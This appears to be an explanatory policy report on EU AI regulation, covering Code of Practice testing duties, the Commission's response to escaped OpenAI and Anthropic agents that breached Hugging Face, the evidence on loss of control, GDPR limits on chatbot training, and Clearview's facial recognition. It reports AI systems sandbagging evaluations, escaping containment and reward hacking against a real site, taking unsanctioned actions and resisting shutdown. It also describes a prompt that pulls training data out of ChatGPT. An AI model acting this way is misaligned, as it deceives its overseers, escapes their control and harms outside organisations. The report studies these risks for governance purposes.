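Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, and reduce the chance that it deceives them by *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole, since few organisations can do this work.

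The Code also requires faster reporting than California does. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has died. For the Hugging Face attack, the report would have been due by July 25, ten days before California's deadline.

### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer an information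 request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A Commission regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how evaluations work. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. When they appoint outside experts, they must consider whether those experts had a contract in the past year with any provider involved. This gives the Commission far more independence than METR and Redwood had when OpenAI decided what they could examine.

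In urgent cases, if the Commission has made a preliminary finding that a company broke the law, it can keep the company's model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Otherwise the process is slower, and a company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported before enforcement began that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

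### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

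Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, later named three topics: security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Nemko Digital, a compliance company, adds that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and what they do with outside evaluators' safety recommendations.

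OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their escaped agents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Reports date these requests to October, but it is unclear whether they were a second round or the same letters sent in August.

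On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

The requests have not yet led to a finding or a fine. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

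### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. On this reading, the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face was not yet a regulated product, so Article 55 did not apply to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Companies normally put a product into service by deliberately supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face.

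The Commission takes a broader view. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the Hugging Face breach, which affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

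The Act's wording supports this view better than the analogy does. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. The Act's preamble calls for precautions over the model's entire life cycle, and the Code cites that passage when it commits companies to managing risks before a model reaches the market. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is operating in those conditions.

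Each of these arguments has a good reply. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition. The word "development" still has a function on the narrow reading, because a company that sells a model must consider risks that arose while building it. A voluntary code cannot extend the law it is based on. The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for a prototype that never reaches the market.

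But the Commission may not need to win that argument. Both companies already sold other models in the EU, and under the Code their safety frameworks must take account of models still in development. A serious incident or near miss involving one model is also a reason to reassess similar models already on sale. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, so officials could ask how OpenAI accounted for the breach in the model's risk assessment. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This route would still leave a gap if a company never released its most dangerous model or anything similar to it.

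### How strong the evidence is

Some critics object that loss of control is too speculative to justify legal duties. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of the evidence. They took eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control and reviewed 19 studies that tested AI models for them. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The majority view decided each score.

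If a study failed badly on any of these questions, they called its evidence speculative. If it scored "caution" on most questions, they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings. A "highly plausible" rating required sound scores on most questions. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

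| Property | What it means | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve an aim | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how success is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a wrong goal that looks right in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
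| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but even there it was unclear whether models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns under artificial prompts. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The best study of situational awareness found evidence against it, although that rating changed when the researchers scored the studies more generously or strictly. None of the 19 studies scored highly for realism.

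These results give sceptics a reasonable case. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the rating was still weak. The two lead authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, so they had no obvious reason to downplay the evidence.

Uuk and colleagues nevertheless argue that regulators should not wait. The low ratings mostly reflect flawed tests rather than sound tests that found nothing. Better research can fill gaps in knowledge, but a loss of control may be irreversible. Fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible, since they could mean letting a model copy itself across the real internet. The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025. The researchers caution against alarm too, and advise regulators not to divert resources from risks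 with stronger evidence.

Events since then have provided somewhat more realistic evidence. The Hugging Face attack happened on the real internet, and METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program, which fits the definition of reward hacking. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. None of this shows that models seek power for its own sake, since OpenAI's agents, for example, were pursuing a test score.

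Weak evidence is a good reason to require more testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, which make up most of the Code, but it is a weaker reason to block a release. If a company set a lenient risk tier for loss of control, the Commission would find it hard to prove from published research that the tier was wrong.

### Whether the Code ranks control above rights

Another objection is that the Code puts loss of control ahead of privacy and equality. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose whether to consider, many of them risks to fundamental rights. Later that month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in protest. They argued that the Act requires companies to assess these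 risks, and that a code of practice has no authority to narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed.

The final text partly reversed this change. When companies list possible risks, the Code requires them to draw on examples that include privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. They then keep only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale. For example, a company might list the risk that its chatbot will reveal personal data. If smaller models leak data just as readily, the company can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models and drop it. Loss of control must stay on the list whatever the company concludes.

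The Code's chairs based their approach on that definition. In their statement, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of systemic risk, and asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks of that kind. The Code is also meant to complement other EU laws. One practical argument for this division is that duties on 5 to 15 companies would miss most of the discrimination by small, cheap hiring programs.

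This reasoning works less well for risks that grow with capability. A stronger model is likely to be better at inferring someone's illness or politics from harmless-looking messages, so this privacy risk could meet the Code's criteria, and the AI Office could insist that companies assess it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks, which suggests that officials don't see rights as optional.

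In practice, the EU has so far put preventing loss of control first. None of the three topics Virkkunen named in the first information requests is directly about privacy or discrimination. Other rules meant to protect those rights may also take effect later. Lawfare reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to as late as December 2027.

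### Rules in other jurisdictions

Few other governments require AI developers to test for loss of control. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, using data up to July 30, 2026. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required developers to evaluate models, so none could compel a test for loss of control.

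Most of their prohibitions would not help either. The survey found that these prohibitions address what a person or company does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI for fraud applies once somebody commits fraud, but a model that can evade shutdown is dangerous before anyone misuses it.

These countries might still benefit from the EU's rules. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. An opposing argument is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and provide the full paperwork only in Europe. Both could be true. If a company trains a model not to resist shutdown, users in Brazil and Kenya will probably get the safer model too, but their governments will have no right to see the test results.

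## Data protection law and chatbot training

The EU protects privacy mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds about them. These rules suit a customer database better than a chatbot, which a company trains on text from millions of people it has never dealt with. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over this use of personal data. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but in 2026 a court annulled the fine without deciding whether the training was lawful.

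### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The GDPR protects personal data even on a public web page, so a company needs a legal basis to copy it, store it and train on it. The law also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there.

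The order covered more than the bug. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and had not told people it was collecting their data. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

In April the Garante offered to lift the block if OpenAI took nine steps. Four of them concerned training directly:

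- publish a notice telling everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, how it trains on their data
- let them object to that use
- correct false statements about them, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests

*Legitimate interests* is a legal basis for using personal data without consent if the company's need outweighs the person's rights. OpenAI chose this basis. Relying on consent would have required it to find and ask every author of every page. By April 28 OpenAI had published a notice, an objection form and an age check. It said only that it was still researching how to correct false statements.

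### The fine and its annulment

The Garante announced its fine in December 2024 and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, explain its data use properly, check users' ages or run an earlier campaign as instructed. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began. OpenAI first drafted a data protection impact assessment almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, which did not support its case.

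OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A legal commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) also questioned the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company that scraped photographs of faces. But the commentator thought the findings were hard to contest.

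OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, decided the appeal on the first alone. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary on February 15, 2024. The Garante had already opened formal proceedings by then but did not issue its decision until November.

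The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before February 2024, and it sent Dublin only the files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to work out what kind of violation had occurred before it could say who was allowed to investigate.

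The ruling of March 18, 2026 therefore left every allegation open. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up. Critics doubt it will do so quickly. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites the privacy group noyb as saying that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major technology companies. Many of those fines are under appeal.

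The temporary block achieved far more than the fine, because it led to a notice and a way to object within a month. The fine led to more than a year of litigation and no payment. After the Rome ruling, national authorities can still issue urgent temporary orders and can still fine companies that have no EU establishment. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that in July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing an EU representative late.

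### The three-step test

Ireland's authority had asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. The Opinion accepts that legitimate interests can justify training without consent, but only if the company passes three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
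2. The processing must be necessary, so the company must have no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.
3. The person's rights and interests must not override the company's interest.

Suppose a company that wants to build a chatbot scrapes a gardening forum, including a 2011 post in which a woman, writing under her own name, says that multiple sclerosis has made it hard to dig. The company's purpose probably passes the first step, since the Opinion gives a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*. A stated purpose of "future AI products" would be too vague.

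The second step is harder. Training a chatbot requires a great deal of ordinary prose, but not this woman's name. If the company can remove names at reasonable cost and train an equally good model, keeping them is not necessary.

In the third step, the regulator asks what she could reasonably have expected. She wrote for other gardeners, long before such chatbots existed, and she has no relationship with the company. However, the post is public, and one post among billions may have little effect on the model. Safeguards can decide the outcome: the company could skip health forums, avoid sites that prohibit scraping, and let people object before training begins. An objection form is much less useful to someone who does not know that the company has the post.

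The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects, and legitimate interests alone are not enough to permit it. Any large scrape of the web will contain both people's posts about their own illnesses and replies that mention someone else's diagnosis. The exception for facts that people have "manifestly" made public about themselves might cover the posts, but it would not cover the replies.

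The Opinion does not settle whether scraping is lawful in general. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that companies must prove they pass the test. Regulators decide case by case. This is sensible for a law that covers everything from research projects to OpenAI, but a developer may not learn whether its training was lawful until years after it ends.

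### Meta's victory in Cologne

Meta planned to start training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe on May 27, 2025. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, but the court refused on May 23.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means. In balancing the competing interests, they gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta had told users in advance, would use only posts that were already public, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could object or make their posts private. The court read the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data narrowly, so that it would cover facts about third parties only once the person concerned asked for removal, an approach borrowed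 from EU case law on search engines.

This was a preliminary decision in urgent proceedings, and its reasoning is hard to apply to scraped text. Meta could notify its users through their accounts, but a company that scrapes a forum usually cannot contact the people who posted there. Even Meta could not notify someone without an account who appeared in a friend's post. The court's approach to sensitive data also puts the burden on people who may not know that anyone has mentioned them.

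### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to reduce this uncertainty. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to data protection are still proposals.

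Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's text, information would not count as personal data for a company that lacked reasonable means of identifying the person. A hospital might, for example, replace its patients' names with codes and give the records to an AI developer, but keep the key to the codes. The hospital would still hold personal data, but the developer might not. If it did not, the GDPR would not restrict its training on the records.

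The other main proposal, Article 88c, would state in the GDPR itself that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A related change would allow for sensitive data that developers did not want but could not entirely keep out of their training sets.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected much of this at first. A draft from February 2026 removed the new definition, and in April governments explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe (2026). The EU's own data protection bodies would have accepted the article with safeguards. The position governments agreed on October 21 brings back the training clause as Article 88bis. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, with new rules on replacing names with codes.

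Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the German complaints that Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment rather than AI training. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions will follow, so the current GDPR will govern chatbot training for some time.

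Supporters want simpler rules and more legal certainty. Irish minister Helen McEntee said the Council's text would simplify the rulebook while "maintaining high standards for data privacy" (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Some businesses think the Council has been too timid. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's retreat from parts of the Commission's plan a step in entirely the wrong direction.

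Critics see the clause as a blanket permission. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the clause would let companies assume that their interests prevail, even when the data comes from people who have never been their customers or from posts that are decades old. It also says the safeguards in the Council's text, such as the right to object, already exist and would apply anyway.

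noyb is right about the safeguards, but its reading of the rest may be too pessimistic. The clause refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains the balancing test. If regulators still have to apply that test, the clause mostly confirms what Opinion 28/2024 already accepts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers rely on legitimate interests today, and that the new rule would put a disputed practice on a firm footing. If courts instead treat the clause as having settled the balance, the third step disappears and the woman on the gardening forum loses her best argument. Parliament could resolve this with one sentence that says which reading it intends.

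### When a model is personal data

Nobody can find a name by looking through a model's weights. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that a language model therefore does not store personal data, even if its developer trained it on some. Under that view, people's rights to access, correct and delete their personal data would apply to the training data and the chatbot's answers, but not to the model itself.

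Opinion 28/2024 takes the stricter view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it is "insignificant", as Euronews (2024) reported. This applies to both deliberate extraction and ordinary queries that happen to reveal someone's data. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

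Research on *memorisation*, in which a model learns passages of its training data word for word, supports the EDPB's approach. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. OpenAI could block that prompt, but this would not remove the passages from the model.

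In earlier work, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, how often a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. A biography copied across hundreds of sites can probably be recovered from a model, but a phone number on one obscure page probably can't. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training, but they can rarely show that a model has memorised nothing.

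If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to everyone who runs a copy of it, including a small company that downloaded the weights for free. The Opinion says that unlawful training does not by itself make later use of an anonymous model unlawful. A developer that collected data unlawfully therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, and the regulator has to test that claim.

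### Why erasure is hard

A shop can delete a customer's address by finding the record and removing it, but a model has no such record. During training, each passage of text slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later passages change the same weights again. By the end, nobody can separate one person's contribution from everyone else's.

The reliable way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete the text and retrain from scratch, which no company will do with a frontier model for each request. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. To erase one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it.

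If the training data is split into 100 parts, handling one request takes about 1% of the computation needed for a full retraining. But this advantage shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If 100 people each have data in one randomly chosen part, their requests will affect about 63 parts on average (100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)). The combined system also tends to perform worse, because each small model has learned from only 1% of the data.

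Most work on large language models therefore uses approximate *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain text. One common method reverses the usual training step, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted passage. The developer has to do this enough to remove the information, but doing it too much makes the model worse at everything else.

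It can also be difficult to tell whether unlearning has worked. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had supposedly forgotten some material. They compressed the models by rounding their weights to fewer digits, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, the models retained an average of 21% of the material before compression and 83% afterwards. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

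A company can also filter the chatbot's output so that it refuses to discuss a particular person. This is quick, and it may be all that someone harmed by a false accusation needs. But the information stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the filter. The Garante seems to have anticipated this problem in 2023, when it asked OpenAI to delete any data the company could not correct. OpenAI could delete data from the training set, but that would not remove it from GPT-4, which had already been trained.

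### Differential privacy

Developers can avoid some of these problems by limiting, before training starts, how much a model can learn from any one passage. *Differential privacy* is the standard mathematical guarantee of this kind. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra passage. A training method *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set of possible results *S*:

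*P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much the passage can change the probability of any result, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When both are 0, the passage makes no difference, and the model cannot learn from it. When *ε* is 2, *e^ε* is about 7.4. If a model trained without the passage had a 1% chance of revealing a certain phone number, a model trained with it would have at most about a 7.4% chance, ignoring *δ*.

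This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a passage was in the training data could, in the worst case, become 88% sure (7.4 ÷ 8.4) after studying a model with *ε* = 2. Real attacks are usually much less successful than this, and for a passage that appears only once, the guarantee makes word-for-word memorisation very unlikely.

To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much each passage can influence any update to the model's weights, then add random noise. The noise hides individual passages but also obscures some of what the model is supposed to learn. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch, with *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The company found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training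 passages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained without the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11% | 40% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26% | 38% |

Most ARC questions have four options, so VaultGemma scored little better than random guessing on that test. Google compared VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Companies selling leading chatbots are unlikely to accept such a loss in performance voluntarily, and the GDPR does not require them to.

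VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence rather than each person. If facts about someone appear in five sequences, the effective *ε* can rise to 10, and *e¹⁰* is about 22,000, too large to be a meaningful limit. The guarantee therefore gives real protection to a private person mentioned once, but not to someone whose address has spread across many sites.

### What a model can infer

A model can reveal facts about people who were never in its training data. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models real Reddit comments and asked for each writer's location, age, income and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The clues were often small. A complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, suggests that the writer drives in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common.

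Models can also identify the people behind anonymous accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built an automated system to do this. A language model first extracts identifying details, such as a profession or home town, from a person's posts. The system then searches a second set of profiles for similar people. Finally, a model compares the closest candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person.

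The researchers tested the system on accounts whose true matches they already knew. One test linked users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. Another split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to rejoin the halves. In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. With 1,000 accounts, that would mean about 680 correct matches and 75 false ones. The best older method found almost none at the same accuracy. People who link their accounts openly may be easier to identify than those who try to hide, so the rate for a careful whistleblower could be much lower. Even so, an investigator used to need hours to identify each person, and the time required protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

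Rules on collecting training data would not have prevented any of these identifications. The person running the system supplied the authors' posts, so the models did not need to have memorised them. A developer could pass all three steps of the EDPB's test, honour every erasure request and train with differential privacy, and its model would still recognise a hook turn as a clue to Melbourne. The model learned about the city's roads from many ordinary texts, and differential privacy is designed to preserve that kind of general knowledge.

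The GDPR applies to inferences because a conclusion about an identifiable person is personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that facts which indirectly reveal something sensitive get the same strict protection as the sensitive fact. A company that guesses at users' illnesses from their messages and sells the guesses to advertisers can therefore break the law even if it collected the messages properly. But a regulator has to discover that the company made the inference, which users cannot see. If a stalker or a foreign intelligence service runs the model, the regulator may be unable to fine anyone.

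Cheap identification also weakens the case for the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which depends on whether a company has reasonable means of identifying the person. Records that were anonymous to an AI developer in 2023 may no longer be anonymous to the same developer, even if the records haven't changed.

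## Bans on facial recognition and limits on state surveillance

European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police, for copying billions of faces from the web. The fines have had little effect. The EU AI Act bans this kind of copying, along with most live facial recognition by police, but it exempts national security. In the United States, Anthropic tried to use its contract terms to limit state surveillance. The Pentagon responded in 2026 by excluding the company from its supply chain, and two courts have since disagreed on whether it was allowed to.

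### How Clearview identifies a stranger

Clearview uses programs called crawlers to copy images of faces from public web pages. Software turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its features, and stores the vector with the picture and related data. According to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the database holds tens of billions of images.

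Suppose a detective uploads a still from a shop's security camera. The system computes a vector from the still and looks for stored vectors close to it. Even if the suspect has never put a picture online, one result might be a wedding photograph that a cousin posted years ago on a page that names the guests.

The result depends on how close two vectors must be to count as a match. Loosening this threshold finds more true matches but also returns more strangers who look alike.

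### Fines without payment

Five European authorities fined Clearview for using people's faces without a legal basis under data protection law.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

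The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of it. The company told the Dutch authority that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

Clearview appealed in Britain and at first won. In October 2023 a tribunal accepted that the company served only police and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and concluded that this work fell outside the GDPR, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that serving foreign police forces does not exempt a private company from the law. It also held that "behavioural monitoring", one of the activities that bring a foreign company under the GDPR, includes automatically collecting and sorting faces for others to search later.

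That ruling settled only whether the regulator had jurisdiction, and the case went back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. By then, almost three and a half years had passed since the penalty (5 Essex Chambers, *The Data Brief*). In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to an update in the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

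Even a final victory would not make Clearview pay. A regulator can collect a fine if the company has a bank account, an office or customers in its jurisdiction, and Clearview had none of these in Europe. American courts generally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. Italy's block on ChatGPT worked within a month because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, but Clearview had no European business to lose.

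Some regulators and campaigners have therefore targeted the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. A criminal case is a greater threat to a manager who wants to travel to Europe than a fine is to the company.

### A settlement paid in shares

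Clearview could not ignore American courts so easily. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. With millions of possible claimants, the damages could have been far more than Clearview was worth.

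The parties to a nationwide class action therefore settled for a stake in Clearview. A federal judge in Chicago approved the deal in March 2025. It gives the class a 23% stake, which the lawyers valued at about $52 million, payable if the company goes public or is sold. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue over a limited period. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its practices. The settlement also gives the victims a financial interest in Clearview selling more searches, because that would make their stake worth more.

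The American Civil Liberties Union settled an earlier Illinois case against Clearview in 2022. The settlement produced much less money, but it probably did more for privacy than the shares. Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, and to Illinois police for five years, so a stalker or an employer can no longer simply buy a subscription.

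### What the EU prohibits

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and cover all AI systems regardless of when they went on sale, according to the European Commission. A company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One prohibition covers the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build or expand a recognition database. A police force can still search the web for pictures of one missing child, because that search is targeted. A European force that subscribes to a service like Clearview's takes a serious legal risk.

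It is much less clear that the ban protects Europeans from Clearview. The Act applies to companies that sell an AI system, put one into service or use one in the EU. A company that scrapes Europeans' photographs from servers in America and serves only American police probably does none of these things. The Upper Tribunal read the GDPR as reaching further, because it can apply to a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour in Europe. The ban may therefore prevent Clearview from gaining European customers without removing Europeans' photographs from its database.

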